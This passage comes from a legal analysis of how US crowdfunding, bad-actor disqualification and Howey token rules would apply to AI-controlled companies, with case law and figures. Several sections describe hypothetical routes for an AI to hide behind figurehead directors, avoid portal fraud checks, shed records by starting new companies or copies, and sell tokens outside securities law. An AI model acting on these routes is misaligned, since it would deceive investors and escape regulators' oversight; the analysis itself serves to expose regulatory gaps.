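- If both are at least $124,000, the limit is 10 percent of whichever is greater, up to $124,000.

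A teacher who earns $60,000 and has a net worth of $40,000 may therefore invest up to $3,000 a year. An engineer who earns $150,000 and has a net worth of $180,000 may invest up to $18,000. If the engineer's net worth were $100,000, the limit would fall to $7,500.

These limits are much tighter than those of Regulation A. Someone with an income of $80,000 and a net worth of $50,000 can put up to $8,000 into a single Tier 2 offering, but only up to $4,000 a year into all crowdfunding offerings combined. The intermediary may take investors' word for their income, wealth and earlier purchases unless it has reason to doubt them.

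Buyers generally cannot resell for a year, except to the company, an accredited investor or a family member, or in a registered offering. An investor who discovered after a month that an AI ran the company would have few ways to sell.

### Form C and the accounts

Before the offering begins, the company must file an offering statement on Form C. It describes the business, the main risks, the planned use of the money and the number of employees. It also lists the directors and officers, their business experience over the past three years, and anyone who holds at least 20 percent of the votes, directly or through others.

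The list of officers in Form C must include any "persons" who do an officer's job without the title. An AI is not a person under the 1933 Act, so on a literal reading the company could leave it off. Omitting the AI would probably not help, because Form C must also include any material information needed to keep the rest from misleading investors. Under section 4A(c) of the Act, investors can sue the company, its directors and its top officers over a material falsehood. Defendants escape liability only if they prove they did not know of the falsehood and could not have discovered it with reasonable care.

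The accounts that a company must provide depend on the maximum it will accept, plus anything it has raised through crowdfunding in the past 12 months:

| Amount | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Up to $124,000 | Accounts and tax figures that the chief executive certifies |
| $124,000 to $618,000 | Accounts that an independent accountant has reviewed |
| $618,000 to $1,235,000 | Reviewed accounts for a company's first crowdfunding, audited accounts after that |
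| Above $1,235,000 | Audited accounts |

In a review, the accountant mainly questions management and looks for figures that seem odd. An auditor also tests the figures against evidence such as bank records. An AI-controlled company that wanted to raise more than $1,235,000 would have to satisfy an auditor, as it would under Tier 2 of Regulation A. But the accounts cover two years or the time since the company was formed, whichever is shorter, so the auditor of a month-old company might have little to check beyond a bank balance.

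### Three weeks in public

The intermediary must display the company's disclosures for at least 21 days before any sale. Investors can commit money during this time, and can cancel for any reason until 48 hours before the deadline. If the company makes a material change, investors who don't reconfirm within five business days get their money back.

Most intermediaries that specialise in crowdfunding are funding portals, which may host offerings but may not recommend them, solicit purchases or handle investors' money. The money goes to a bank, credit union or broker. The portal can have it released to the company only after the company reaches its target, the cancellation period ends and the 21 days pass. If the company misses its target, investors get all their money back.

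An AI that raised money through crowdfunding could not use the money for three weeks, a waiting period that Rule 506 does not impose. During those weeks, anyone could read the company's disclosures, and any investor with an account could question its claims.

The rules also restrict where the AI could make its pitch. Once the company has filed Form C, a notice that advertises the terms may contain little more than those terms, basic facts about the company and a link to the platform. An AI could email such a notice to strangers, but it would have to discuss the terms with them on the platform's public message board. Anyone who posts there for the company must disclose the connection, though the rules do not require disclosing that software wrote the post. Funding portals must keep records of these messages for five years, so investigators could later read the AI's posts.

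### What the portal must check

A company may use only one intermediary for an offering. It must be a broker or funding portal that has registered with the SEC and joined FINRA. Before it admits a company, it must do three things:

- It must have a reasonable basis to believe that the company complies with the crowdfunding rules. It may rely on the company's own statements about this unless it has reason to question them.
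- It must check the background and securities enforcement history of the company and of each officer, director and 20 percent owner. It must refuse the company if past misconduct disqualifies any of them.
- It must turn the company away if it has good reason to think that fraud is possible or that investors would be at risk in some other way.

If the portal learns of such a problem later, it must cancel the offering and direct the return of investors' money.

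A portal must also refuse a company if the portal reasonably believes it cannot adequately assess the risk of fraud. This may be the hardest condition for a company that openly says an AI runs it. A portal can look up a human's criminal record, but it has no comparable way to find out whether an AI will spend the money as promised. Some portals might still accept the company if it has audited accounts and a named human controls its bank account. The condition is much less of an obstacle if the company hides the AI, because the portal then has no particular reason to doubt its assessment of the risk.

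### The TruCrowd case

In September 2021 the SEC (2021) brought its first case involving Regulation Crowdfunding, more than five years after the first offerings. It alleged that Robert Shumake was behind two cannabis and hemp companies that raised $1,020,100 and $888,180 on a portal called TruCrowd. Shumake had a criminal conviction that might have deterred investors, and he allegedly hid his role with the help of two associates, including Nicole Birch, the first company's chief executive. The SEC alleged that all three diverted investors' money for personal use.

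The SEC also sued TruCrowd and its chief executive, Vincent Petrescu, an accountant. The law firm Troutman (2021) says the SEC sued him as the "gatekeeper". Petrescu allegedly did not act on red flags, such as Shumake's conviction and his part in the offerings.

Birch, Petrescu and TruCrowd settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC (2022). TruCrowd had to pay a $97,500 penalty and give up $129,380, including interest. Petrescu had to pay a $9,700 penalty. Birch had to pay a $200,000 penalty and give up about $600,000, and can no longer serve as an officer or director of a public company.

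This is close to the figurehead case, since the person allegedly in control was not the one named to investors. Shumake, however, had a record that a background check could find. If an AI had been giving Birch instructions, a search of criminal and enforcement records would have found nothing about it. The only red flag would have been that someone or something other than the chief executive was making the decisions, which the compulsory background check does not cover. The case gives portals a reason to follow up on such signs, although a $9,700 penalty is a fairly weak one.

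### Ten years of offerings

Companies had launched 10,899 offerings by July 2026 and attracted $2.95 billion in commitments, an average of about $271,000 per offering, according to Crowdfund Capital Advisors' *The IPO Pipeline Begins in the Exempt Markets* (2026). The firm reports a completion rate of 78.8 percent, but this is a poor guide to a company's chances of raising millions, because a company can set a low target and accept more. Only 94 offerings, fewer than one in a hundred, had raised $4.5 million or more, though the cap was too low to allow this for the first several years.

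The median crowdfunding issuer had about $80,000 in assets, $10,000 in revenue and three employees, according to SEC economists' data in freewritings.law's *SEC Releases Data on Regulation A and Regulation Crowdfunding Offerings* (2025). A software company run by an AI, with one or two human employees, would look quite ordinary in this market. But the companies that raised money tended to be older and larger, with more revenue and employees.

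Crowdfund Capital Advisors describes fraud as "de minimis". The firm's principals helped write the framework behind the crowdfunding law and are campaigning for a higher cap, so this is not independent evidence. The small number of prominent cases could mean that fraud is rare or that nobody pursues it. The firm's figures imply an average investment of about $1,230, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover that. A fraudulent company that failed would also be hard to tell apart from the many startups that fail honestly.

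### Proposals for a $20 million cap

In 2020 the SEC voted to raise the crowdfunding cap from about $1 million to $5 million. Participants at the March 2026 small business forum recommended raising it to $20 million. The SEC replied in its *Report on the 45th Annual Forum* (2026) that it would consider this when it updates the exempt offering rules. In July, Crowdfund Capital Advisors resubmitted a petition for the same figure, with automatic increases for inflation.

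Sherwood Neiss, who runs the firm, argued for the change in Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Small Business Forum Report*. A company that reaches the $5 million cap must either pay for a Regulation A offering, which Neiss says takes six to twelve months, or turn to private placements and leave out its small investors. The firm counts 323 companies that ran crowdfunding offerings alongside Rule 506(c) sales, and those sales raised another $422.6 million with less disclosure. Neiss also argues that larger offerings would give portals the income to vet companies better.

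That last argument could also support the opposite conclusion. Portals often charge a percentage of the money raised, so a larger offering would pay for more checking, but the portal would also lose a larger fee by refusing it. The proposal would leave the portal's duties as they are, so a company with a hidden AI in control could raise four times as much after the same background check.

Newsroom America reported that an SEC advisory committee was due to discuss crowdfunding on 27 October. In November, Alois (2026) reported in *There Are Other Changes Needed If Reg CF Funding Cap Is Raised* that participants at a recent meeting of the committee had firmly supported a higher cap, but wrote only that the SEC "may consider" it. The SEC does not appear to have proposed a higher cap by early December.

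### Raising the $4 million from a crowd

An offering of $4 million fits under the current $5 million cap, but finding enough investors is harder. Crowdfund Capital Advisors estimates that an offering needs roughly 40 investors for every $100,000, or about 1,600 investors averaging $2,500 each for $4 million. Even the poorest investor may lawfully invest that much, but many would invest less. At the average investment of $1,230, the company would need more than 3,200 investments.

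The company could reduce these numbers by also selling to accredited investors, either in the same offering or in a Rule 506(c) sale alongside it. If those investors provided $3 million, the company would need only about 400 people from the crowd. However, some investors may see crowdfunding as a bad sign. Speakers at the March forum mentioned a stigma attached to companies that use it.

The company could meet the two-month deadline if it already has audited accounts and access to EDGAR. The 21 days would leave more than five weeks for Form C, the portal's checks and any extra time the offering needed.

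Accountable founders with clean records would have little trouble with the portal. A figurehead director with a clean record would pass the same background check, and the rules do not require the portal to interview the director or ask who makes the decisions. As with a Tier 2 offering, the auditor and the investors would have to find that out themselves.

In the no-person case, a seller without a company fails the legal-form condition. A memberless LLC chartered by a US state might meet it. But if the LLC had no officers, directors or voting owners, its Form C would list no one for the portal to check, and if the portal could not assess the risk of fraud, it would have to refuse the LLC.

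## Whom do the bad-actor rules exclude?

A portal runs its background check to find people whose past misconduct bars the company from crowdfunding. Rule 504, Rule 506 and Regulation A impose nearly the same bars, known as the "bad-actor" rules. If any covered person has a disqualifying record, the company loses the exemption.

Regulation A has had bad-actor rules since at least the 1950s. Rule 506 had none until 2013, when the SEC's *Disqualification of Felons and Other "Bad Actors" From Rule 506 Offerings* put them into effect. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, had ordered the SEC to write them.

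### Covered persons

Rule 506(d) covers:

- the issuer, any predecessor and any affiliated issuer
- the issuer's directors, executive officers, general partners and managing members, and any other officer who participates in the offering
- anyone who beneficially owns 20 percent or more of the issuer's voting shares, measured by voting power
- any promoter connected with the issuer at the time of the sale
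- the investment manager, if the issuer is a pooled investment fund
- anyone who receives payment, directly or indirectly, for soliciting buyers
- the general partners and managing members of those investment managers and solicitors, and the directors, executive officers and participating officers of any of these firms

A vendor that rents out a fundraising AI for a share of the proceeds would probably be a paid solicitor, so the bad-actor rules would apply to its own record.

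The Regulation A list, in eCFR's *Disqualification provisions*, is the same except that it omits fund managers. The crowdfunding list, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), also omits them but covers every officer, even those who take no part in the offering. The SEC's 2026 token proposal would apply the Regulation A rule to both of its new exemptions, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

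The SEC first proposed that Rule 506 cover all officers and anyone with 10 percent of any class of shares. Commenters objected that some firms have many officers in name only, and that a 10 percent holder might have no influence over the managers or even be fighting them. The SEC agreed that a test based only on job titles would be too broad, so the final rule depends more on what people do. This change brings the rule closer to covering an AI that runs a company without a title, but the rule probably still doesn't cover one.

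### Disqualifying events

The events are almost identical under all three sets of rules:

| Event | How long it counts |
|---|---|
| Criminal conviction connected with buying or selling securities, a false SEC filing, or the business of a broker, adviser or similar firm | 10 years, or 5 for the issuer, its predecessors and affiliated issuers |
| Court injunction or restraining order on the same subjects | 5 years, if still in force |
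| Bar by a state securities, insurance or banking regulator, a federal banking or credit union agency, or the derivatives regulator | While the bar lasts |
| Final order by one of those regulators based on fraudulent, manipulative or deceptive conduct | 10 years |
| SEC order that suspends, limits or bars a securities professional | While it has effect |
| SEC cease-and-desist order over intentional fraud or a breach of section 5 | 5 years, if still in force |
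| Suspension or expulsion from an exchange or a body such as FINRA, or a bar from working for its members, for unfair conduct | While it lasts |
| Involvement, as issuer or underwriter, in a filing that the SEC blocked or suspended | 5 years, and also during an investigation into whether to do so |
| US Postal Service order over false representations | 5 years, and also while a temporary order is in force |

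The exclusion period starts on the date of the conviction or order, not the date of the misconduct. If a court convicted a promoter in March 2018 of selling fake bonds in 2012, the conviction counts until March 2028. A settlement with a regulator can count too, even if no hearing took place.

The table leaves out many kinds of misconduct. A conviction for burglary or computer hacking disqualifies someone only if it has one of the listed connections to securities. An SEC fine does not disqualify anyone by itself, and neither does losing a private lawsuit.

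Disqualification also removes only certain exemptions. The company may still register its securities, and Regulation D lets it claim any other exemption whose conditions it meets. Section 4(a)(2), for example, has no bad-actor rule of its own, but a company relying on it directly would lose Rule 506's clearer conditions and protection from state registration.

### Reasonable care

A company keeps the exemption if it proves that it did not know of the disqualification and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. Reasonable care requires a factual inquiry, whose scope depends on the circumstances. Companies typically send each covered person a questionnaire, and some also search court and regulatory records.

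An AI could do these searches cheaply, so a company that wants to comply should have little trouble doing so. The defence is little help to a company whose managers are hiding someone, because the company would struggle to show that it did not know. If a company discovers an old conviction during an offering, it must stop relying on the exemption unless it gets a waiver or removes the person. Under Regulation A and the crowdfunding rules, it has to check 20 percent owners only as of the date it files.

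### Waivers

The SEC can waive disqualification for good cause and has delegated this power to the director of its Division of Corporation Finance. The court or regulator that issued the original order can also lift the disqualification by stating in writing that it should not apply.

The SEC's *Waivers of Disqualification under Regulation A and Rules 505 and 506* (2017) explains how staff decide whether to grant a waiver. They consider who was responsible for the misconduct, how long it lasted, what the applicant has done to prevent a repeat, and how much harm a refusal would cause. The applicant has the burden of proof, which is much heavier after a criminal conviction or intentional fraud in a sale of securities.

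Staff generally look favourably on an applicant that has removed the people responsible for the misconduct. An AI-controlled company could benefit from this by replacing its figurehead director while the AI that made the decisions stayed in charge. Staff also count it against an applicant if a "control person" who committed the misconduct still has influence, but they could apply this to the AI only if they knew about it and were willing to treat it as a control person.

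Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018) reported that major banks and investment firms had received most of the nearly 200 waivers granted over ten years. It also counted 565 settlements since 2008 that closed companies or disqualified them from trading privileges, and nearly all involved smaller firms. Roll Call did this analysis with the law professor Velikonja (2019), whose database of SEC enforcement actions covers more than 15,000 defendants.

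These counts do not show that the SEC favours large firms, because nobody outside the agency knows how many firms of each size applied. Knight made this objection to an earlier study by Velikonja. He also cited a 2015 speech in which the SEC's chair said the agency had approved only about half of the requests for two types of bad-actor waiver over the previous year and a half. More recent figures would be useful, since the policy has changed several times.

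In 2019 the SEC began considering waiver requests together with settlement offers. It stopped in 2021 over concerns that waivers could become bargaining chips, according to freewritings.law's *Statement by SEC Chairman on the Simultaneous Consideration of Settlement Offers* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *SEC Resets Stated Waiver Policy* reports that Chairman Paul Atkins restored the practice in September 2025. A firm can now learn whether it will keep its exemptions before it commits to a settlement.

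A month later SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, went further in *Improving the Waiver Process and Rules Governing Certain Disqualifications* (2025), proposing that certain waivers take effect unless the SEC objects within ten business days. Cases involving intentional fraud, a US felony conviction or an industry bar would not qualify. SIFMA argues that the vast majority of requests arise from matters that clearly should not disqualify anyone, but its members would benefit from the change.

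An AI-controlled startup would probably gain little from easier waivers, because a small company's managers can form a new company for a few hundred dollars instead. A bank applies for a waiver because it cannot easily abandon its name and start again.

### A rule that depends on records

The bad-actor rules work only if misconduct leaves a record attached to someone others can still identify years later. Humans are fairly easy to identify because they have birth dates and fingerprints, and the SEC generally requires brokers' staff to be fingerprinted. Companies are easier to replace, so the rules also cover their predecessors and the people in charge.

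In the first, a promoter with a recent conviction for securities fraud founds a company and runs it from behind a director with a clean record. The law deals with this well, because a promoter who acts "directly or indirectly" is a covered person, and someone who makes the company's policy can count as an executive officer without having the title. The company therefore has no exemption, even if the promoter's role goes unnoticed. The difficulty is detecting that role, as in the TruCrowd case.

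In the second case, an AI runs the company through a human figurehead with a clean record. The company passes, as a human fraudster would the first time. If the SEC later sanctions the company and its director, both acquire records, but the AI, unlike the human fraudster, does not.

Suppose the SEC orders Company A to stop selling unregistered shares, and the AI that ran it then runs Company B, which has a different director and different owners. The order disqualifies Company A for five years but probably has no effect on Company B. According to the SEC's guide for small companies, the rules cover an affiliated issuer only if it is issuing securities in the same offering, so common control alone would not disqualify Company B.

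Company A's record would count if Company A had founded Company B, held 20 percent of its votes, or been its predecessor. In SEC rules, a predecessor is generally a company whose main business and assets the new one acquired. The law treats an AI as property, so a company that owned little besides its AI might pass on its record by selling the AI. But many companies rent access to a model that a developer owns, so they would have no AI to sell.

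In the fourth case, a fresh copy of the AI runs Company B while the original stays with Company A. Company A has transferred nothing to Company B, so the argument about predecessors is even weaker. It is also unclear whether a record should attach to the underlying model or to a single copy. If 10,000 companies used the same model and the record attached to that model, one company's fraud would disqualify the other 9,999. A record attached to a single copy would not carry over to the next copy. Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to solve this problem of "thick" identity.

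### Could an AI be a covered person?

Three of the categories might seem to describe an AI that directs a company.

An "executive officer" includes the president, vice presidents in charge of major functions, and "any other person who performs similar policy making functions". An AI that set the company's prices, hired its staff and decided how to spend the proceeds would perform such policy making functions.

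A "promoter" is a person who takes the initiative in founding the business, alone or with others. An AI could take that initiative. The term also covers someone who, in connection with the founding, receives at least 10 percent of a class of the issuer's securities or of the proceeds from selling that class.

A "beneficial owner" under these rules can be a company as well as a human. SEC staff interpret the term to include any person who directly or indirectly has or shares the power to vote the stock. An AI that controlled a holding company could have this power in practice.

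Each definition, however, refers to a person, and an AI by itself is not a person under the 1933 Act. The SEC's guide likewise describes a promoter as an "individual or legal entity". A court might stretch the definition of executive officer to cover an AI, since the SEC deliberately based that definition on function, but the court would be reading the word "person" contrary to the statute.

Even if a court did so, or the SEC amended its rules to mention AI systems, there would be no disqualifying event to find, because courts do not convict software and regulators issue orders against people and companies. Adding AI systems to the list of covered persons would accomplish little unless some authority could make findings against a particular AI and others could recognise that AI later.

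### The people and companies around the AI

The rules might not need to cover the AI, because they already cover the issuer, its main owners and, in many cases, whoever deployed the AI. Someone who tells an AI to start a company and raise money has arguably taken the initiative in founding it "indirectly". The SEC's guide says that legal entities between a promoter and the issuer make no difference, and software probably makes none either. Regulation D is also unavailable for any scheme to evade registration, even one that technically complies. The SEC could try to use this against a series of companies controlled by the same AI.

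This reply is convincing for the accountable-founder case, where the rules work much as they do for any other startup. It is less convincing when an AI founded the company without being told to. The person who deployed the AI might then have taken no initiative in founding the company, and a developer that merely sells access to a model almost certainly took none. To prove a scheme, the SEC would first have to connect several companies that have no named person in common.

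In the no-person case, the only covered person might be the new memberless LLC itself, which would have no record. It would then pass Rule 506's bad-actor test more easily than a company with ten experienced directors.

The rules could still slow down an AI that kept offending through figureheads, because after each sanction it might need a new director as well as a new company. Forming a company costs little, but people willing to risk a fraud judgment are presumably harder to find. An AI that used Rule 506 might not face this limit, because it might not need a figurehead.

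### Does disqualification reduce fraud?

There is very little evidence on whether disqualification prevents misconduct. Velikonja's research on waivers addresses a different question, namely who receives them. Knight argues that there is no proof that waivers encourage firms to commit further misconduct, but that is not evidence that disqualification prevents any.

A comparison of fraud before and after the bad-actor rules for Rule 506 would be hard to interpret, because the rules took effect on 23 September 2013, the same day the SEC began to allow companies to advertise offerings under Rule 506(c). Either change could have caused a later rise or fall in fraud. Many frauds in private offerings are also never discovered, and the data do not include offerings that convicted promoters decided not to attempt.

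The rules probably deter some known offenders, since careful investors and brokers ask whether the rules apply and a false answer creates further liability. This deterrence would be a benefit even if nobody can measure it. But it depends on the offender having a past to hide, so evidence that it works on humans would be little reason to expect it to work on AI systems.

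## When is selling a token the same as selling a security?

The rules described so far apply only to sales of securities. A company that sells digital tokens instead of shares can argue that the tokens are not securities. A token is an entry on a blockchain that its holder can transfer to other people. Some tokens give access to a service, some carry votes, and some have no function.

AI systems can already issue tokens. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes tools that let an AI agent manage a crypto wallet and deploy smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). ElizaOS, a framework for building such agents, offers one that launches tokens, manages their market and runs campaigns to promote them.

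According to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), projects that offer AI agents as managers of pooled crypto investments have peaked at valuations above $3 billion. The combined value of AI-agent tokens peaked in January 2025 and had fallen 88 to 99 percent by mid-year. Other speculative tokens fell over the same months, so the drop is weak evidence of how well the agents traded.

### The orange groves

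Whether a token sale is a sale of securities usually depends on whether it involves an "investment contract". The 1933 Act does not define that term, so courts use the definition in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946).

The Howey Company owned citrus groves in Florida. It planted about 500 acres a year, kept half and sold the other half to finance more planting. Most buyers were business and professional people from other states who knew nothing about growing fruit, and many were guests at a hotel the company owned. They typically bought an acre or two in a narrow, unfenced strip.

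A sister company offered to look after the trees, usually under a ten-year contract that the buyer could not cancel. It pooled all the fruit and paid each buyer a share of the net profits. Buyers could not enter the land to market the crop without the sister company's consent. The companies told buyers that profits had reached 20 percent in the 1943–44 season.

Two lower courts saw this as an ordinary sale of land with a separate management contract. The Supreme Court held instead that the package was an investment contract, and that an honest mistake about the law did not excuse the companies from registering it. Justice Frankfurter dissented, partly because nine of the 51 buyers had not taken the management contract. The majority replied that offering the package was enough, because the Act covers offers as well as sales.

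### The Howey test applied to tokens

Courts usually divide the Howey test into four parts, and a sale must meet all of them:

- **An investment of money.** Cryptocurrency counts, so an AI that accepted only Ether would still meet this part of the test.
- **A common enterprise.** This usually means that the seller pools the buyers' money and they gain or lose together, as Howey's buyers did. *Cryptocurrencies NFTS and the Expanding Definition of Investment Contract* (2025) criticised the SEC for treating this as unnecessary. The SEC has since accepted that it is necessary, but a token sale that finances a single project will often satisfy it anyway.
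- **An expectation of profit.** Someone who buys $50 of tokens to pay for computing time is a customer. Someone who buys $50,000 of the same tokens and has nothing to compute is probably investing.
- **Profits from the efforts of others.** The 1946 opinion said "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts relaxed this. It is now enough if other people make the essential managerial efforts, meaning those that determine whether the enterprise succeeds. Clerical and technical tasks do not count, even if the enterprise could not run without them.

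An AI manager makes little difference to the payment, the pooling or the hope of profit. It matters mainly for the efforts of others.

### The DAO Report

In July 2017 the SEC (2017) published a report on The DAO, the investment fund that had replaced directors with code and investors' votes. The SEC found that The DAO's tokens were investment contracts, and warned that a token can be a security whatever technology or terminology the seller uses.

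The DAO's token holders were scattered and mostly anonymous, and they could vote only on proposals that human "curators" had approved. In the SEC's view, they therefore depended on the curators and the fund's creators despite having votes. Oren (2018) argued that the SEC had misunderstood The DAO, including on this point.

If token holders really ran a fund themselves, their profits would not come from the efforts of others, and the tokens might not be securities. But the holders might then be personally liable as partners, as the Lido ruling suggests. After an insider exploited a software bug and took millions of dollars from The DAO, some observers argued that The DAO was probably a general partnership, because it had never formed a legal entity (Reyes 2025).

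### What Kik, Telegram and Block.one paid

The report appeared during a boom in initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which a project sells new tokens to finance itself. The SEC later took action against three well-known issuers, accusing each of failing to register. It did not have to prove fraud, so the outcomes are a reasonable guide to the consequences of skipping registration.

Kik ran a messaging app that had lost money for years, and its managers expected the company to run out of money in 2017. The SEC (2019) alleged that Kik sold one trillion tokens for about $100 million, more than $55 million of it from US investors. A judge ruled in September 2020 that these were sales of securities.

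The messaging company Telegram raised more than $1.7 billion from 171 buyers, according to the SEC (2019). It promised to deliver their tokens by the end of October 2019. The SEC obtained an emergency order that month, and in March 2020 a court blocked the delivery.

Block.one sold 900 million tokens. The SEC (2019) noted that the sale began shortly before the DAO Report and continued for nearly a year afterwards. The Block's *Block.one agrees to pay $24M penalty for unregistered EOS ICO* (2019) put the total raised at $4.1 billion.

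| Company | Money raised | Penalty | Penalty as a share of money raised | Money to return to buyers under the SEC case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kik | $100 million | $5 million | 5% | None |
| Telegram | $1.7 billion | $18.5 million | 1.1% | $1.224 billion |
| Block.one | $4.1 billion | $24 million | 0.6% | None |

Besides the SEC's penalty, Block.one agreed in 2021 to pay $27.5 million to settle a lawsuit by investors (Baker McKenzie, 2021). The two sums together were only about 1.3 percent of what it had raised, which a company could easily treat as a business expense. At the rate of the SEC's penalty alone, a company that raised $4 million would pay about $23,000. But a small company could not count on such lenient treatment, and its buyers could also sue to get their money back.

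Telegram's case was much more costly, mainly because the SEC acted before the company had delivered its tokens. The SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors* (2020) reports that Telegram agreed to give back $1.224 billion, about 72 percent of what it had raised. The agreement worked because a court could reach Telegram and the company could still pay. Kik paid its penalty about three years after its sale. An AI that needed money only once could have spent all of it by then.

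Kik and Telegram also tried to use the private placement rules, selling first to a limited group of buyers. Seward & Kissel's *Court Holds That Kik ICO, Like Telegram, Was an Unregistered Securities Offering* (2020) explains that the judge treated Kik's private and public sales as a single offering, so the exemption did not apply. In the other case, the court found that Telegram's 171 private sales were probably part of a larger scheme to distribute tokens to the public. An AI-controlled company would have the same problem if it sold tokens to wealthy buyers who planned to resell them to the public.

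### Ripple and the anonymous buyer

Ripple Labs, a payments company, sold its token XRP directly to institutions and on exchanges, where buyers and sellers do not know each other. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that only the direct sales were securities sales. ArentFox Schiff's *SDNY’s Ripple Decision Could Have a Rippling Effect on SEC Enforcement Actions* puts the direct sales at $728 million, and the exchange sales by Ripple and its senior executives at more than $1 billion.

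Torres reasoned that institutions knew they were paying Ripple and could expect it to use their money to make XRP more valuable. Buyers on an exchange had less reason to expect this because they could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller. Oddly, the ruling protected the institutions but not the exchange buyers, whom Patterson Belknap's *SEC v. Ripple Labs* describes as less sophisticated.

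Later that month Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, rejected this distinction in the SEC's case against another token issuer, Terraform Labs. Rakoff saw nothing in Howey that made the result depend on how someone had bought the token. Terraform had promoted its tokens publicly, leading buyers on exchanges to expect profits from its work too. Fortune (2024) reported that several other judges had since reached their own conclusions, some contradicting Torres.

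Rakoff's view seems more convincing where the seller has advertised widely, since someone who reads the advertisement expects the same profits no matter who sells them the token. The disagreement could matter a great deal for AI sellers, because under Torres's approach, an AI that sold its tokens only through exchanges, without revealing which sales were its own, might not be selling securities.

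In August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay $125 million and prohibited further violations. The payment was about 17 percent of Ripple's direct sales, a far larger share than Kik or Block.one paid. According to Fenwick, she refused to make Ripple give up its proceeds because the SEC had not proved that investors were harmed, and she declined to waive the bad-actor disqualification.

Ripple and the SEC later agreed to reduce the penalty to $50 million if Torres lifted the prohibition, but she refused, as PYMNTS's *Ripple and SEC End Legal Battle by Dropping Appeals* reported. Both sides dropped their appeals on 7 August 2025, according to the SEC's *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen* (2025). The appeals court therefore never decided whether Torres was right about exchange sales.

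### The issuer's promises

The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), issued on 17 March, sets out the SEC's view of how Howey applies to tokens. The SEC treats most tokens much as the Supreme Court treated Howey's land. The land was not a security, but Howey sold it as part of an investment contract. A token that is not itself a security can likewise become subject to an investment contract because of what the issuer promises.

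The issuer must promise essential managerial efforts from which a buyer would reasonably expect to profit. Several things affect whether a promise counts:

- It must come from the issuer or someone the issuer has authorised. Predictions by unconnected fans do not count.
- It must reach buyers before or during the sale. A promise made afterwards does not change the earlier sale.
- It is more likely to count if the issuer makes it in a contract, on its website, through its official social media accounts or in a private message.
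- It is more likely to count if it is specific. A plan with milestones, staff and funding probably creates an investment contract, but a vague promise probably doesn't.

An issuer that publishes a careful business plan is therefore more likely to be selling securities than one that offers buyers only excitement. The SEC classes "meme coins", tokens based on internet jokes and trends, as collectibles whose value comes from supply and demand. It also says that a creator who helps a collectible attract more users is not making essential managerial efforts.

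An AI that sold a meme coin and promised nothing might therefore raise money outside securities law. Other laws against fraud would still apply. Buyers would have little reason to choose its coin over thousands of others, and if the AI tried to attract them by promising to build a business that would make the coin more valuable, it would probably be selling an investment contract.

### When the promises end

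A token can also stop being subject to an investment contract when buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer to carry out the managerial efforts it promised. The issuer may have finished the work, announced widely that it is giving up, or done nothing for so long that nobody still expects it to act.

The SEC uses the issuer's own description of the work to decide whether the issuer has finished it. If the issuer promised to make a network "decentralised", the SEC applies the issuer's definition of that word.

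Even if the issuer's promises have since ended, it still had to register the original sale or fit it within an exemption. The issuer also remains liable for any false statements it made. But later buyers may get no protection from securities law.

The SEC says it will enforce the law in line with this interpretation, but Howey remains binding and a court could read it more broadly. A future SEC could also change the interpretation. Congress has not settled the matter by statute. The House passed the Clarity Act, a bill on crypto markets, in July 2025, but it has not become law.

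### Are an AI's efforts "the efforts of others"?

Suppose a company sells $4 million of tokens and announces that its AI will run a software business. The company will use the profits to buy back tokens, which should raise their price. The buyers have no vote and are not expected to do any work.

The simplest argument that an AI-controlled company's token sale is an investment contract is that the company promised the work, whether employees or software then do it. Howey's sister company already used 75 tractors, and the buyers would have depended on it just as much if it had replaced its skilled staff with robots. The SEC's emphasis on the issuer's promises supports this argument, since a company can promise managerial work that an AI will do.

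This also fits the purpose of the test. The buyers in Howey needed disclosure because they could not manage the groves themselves. People who buy tokens in an AI-run business are just as passive, and they may find the manager harder to understand. If the business has accountable founders or a figurehead director, a company made the promise, so the use of an AI probably makes no difference.

The opposing argument is that an AI, like a blockchain, could perhaps run by itself without creating an investment contract. The SEC calls tokens such as Bitcoin and Ether "digital commodities" because their value comes from supply and demand and from software that already works, not from anyone's managerial efforts.

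The SEC's definitions lend this argument some support. They describe a system as decentralised if it operates autonomously and no "person, entity, or group of persons or entities" controls it. An AI by itself is not a person in US law, and probably not an entity either. Read literally, the definition could therefore cover a system that a single AI controlled completely.

That reading seems wrong in substance. Bitcoin's software applies fixed rules, and nobody relies on its judgement. An AI that chose products, set prices and decided how to spend $4 million would be doing a manager's job. Courts distinguish managerial from clerical work by looking at the work itself, and that distinction doesn't require the manager to be human. The Supreme Court also told courts to look at economic reality instead of form. But the Court's definition refers to the efforts of "the promoter or a third party",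 and the judges in 1946 surely had people and companies in mind.

Even the literal reading would not cover every token. A digital commodity cannot give its holder a right to income or profits, so a token that paid out a share of the AI's earnings would not qualify as one. A court would have to apply the Howey test to it directly.

### After the founders finish their work

The harder cases arise when humans keep a promise and then leave an AI in charge. Suppose two founders sell tokens in January and promise to build an AI investment manager by June. They finish on time, announce that the work is complete and stop working on it. From July the AI makes every investment decision.

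The January sale was an investment contract because buyers relied on the founders to build the system. Someone who buys a token from another holder in July relies entirely on the AI's decisions, and the founders no longer owe any work. Under the SEC's interpretation, the token has probably separated from the investment contract, even though the most important managerial work, which the AI does, has just begun.

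The answer could be different if the founders had promised in the January announcement that the AI would earn returns for holders, or that they would keep improving it, because that promise would still be outstanding in July. They might also find it hard to show that they had really left if they could still retrain the AI or switch it off, since a court might take this control as a sign that buyers still depended on them.

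A similar business model already exists. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* describes Eliza, formerly ai16z, as an attempt to build fully autonomous trading agents with capital from a publicly traded token. Most disputes over how Howey applies to AI will probably involve projects like this, with human founders whose past statements a court can examine.

### A token with nobody behind it

In the no-person case, an AI writes the business plan, sells the tokens and tells buyers that it will run the business. These buyers are in much the same position as the buyers in Howey, because they have put money into a single enterprise and expect someone or something else to make it profitable.

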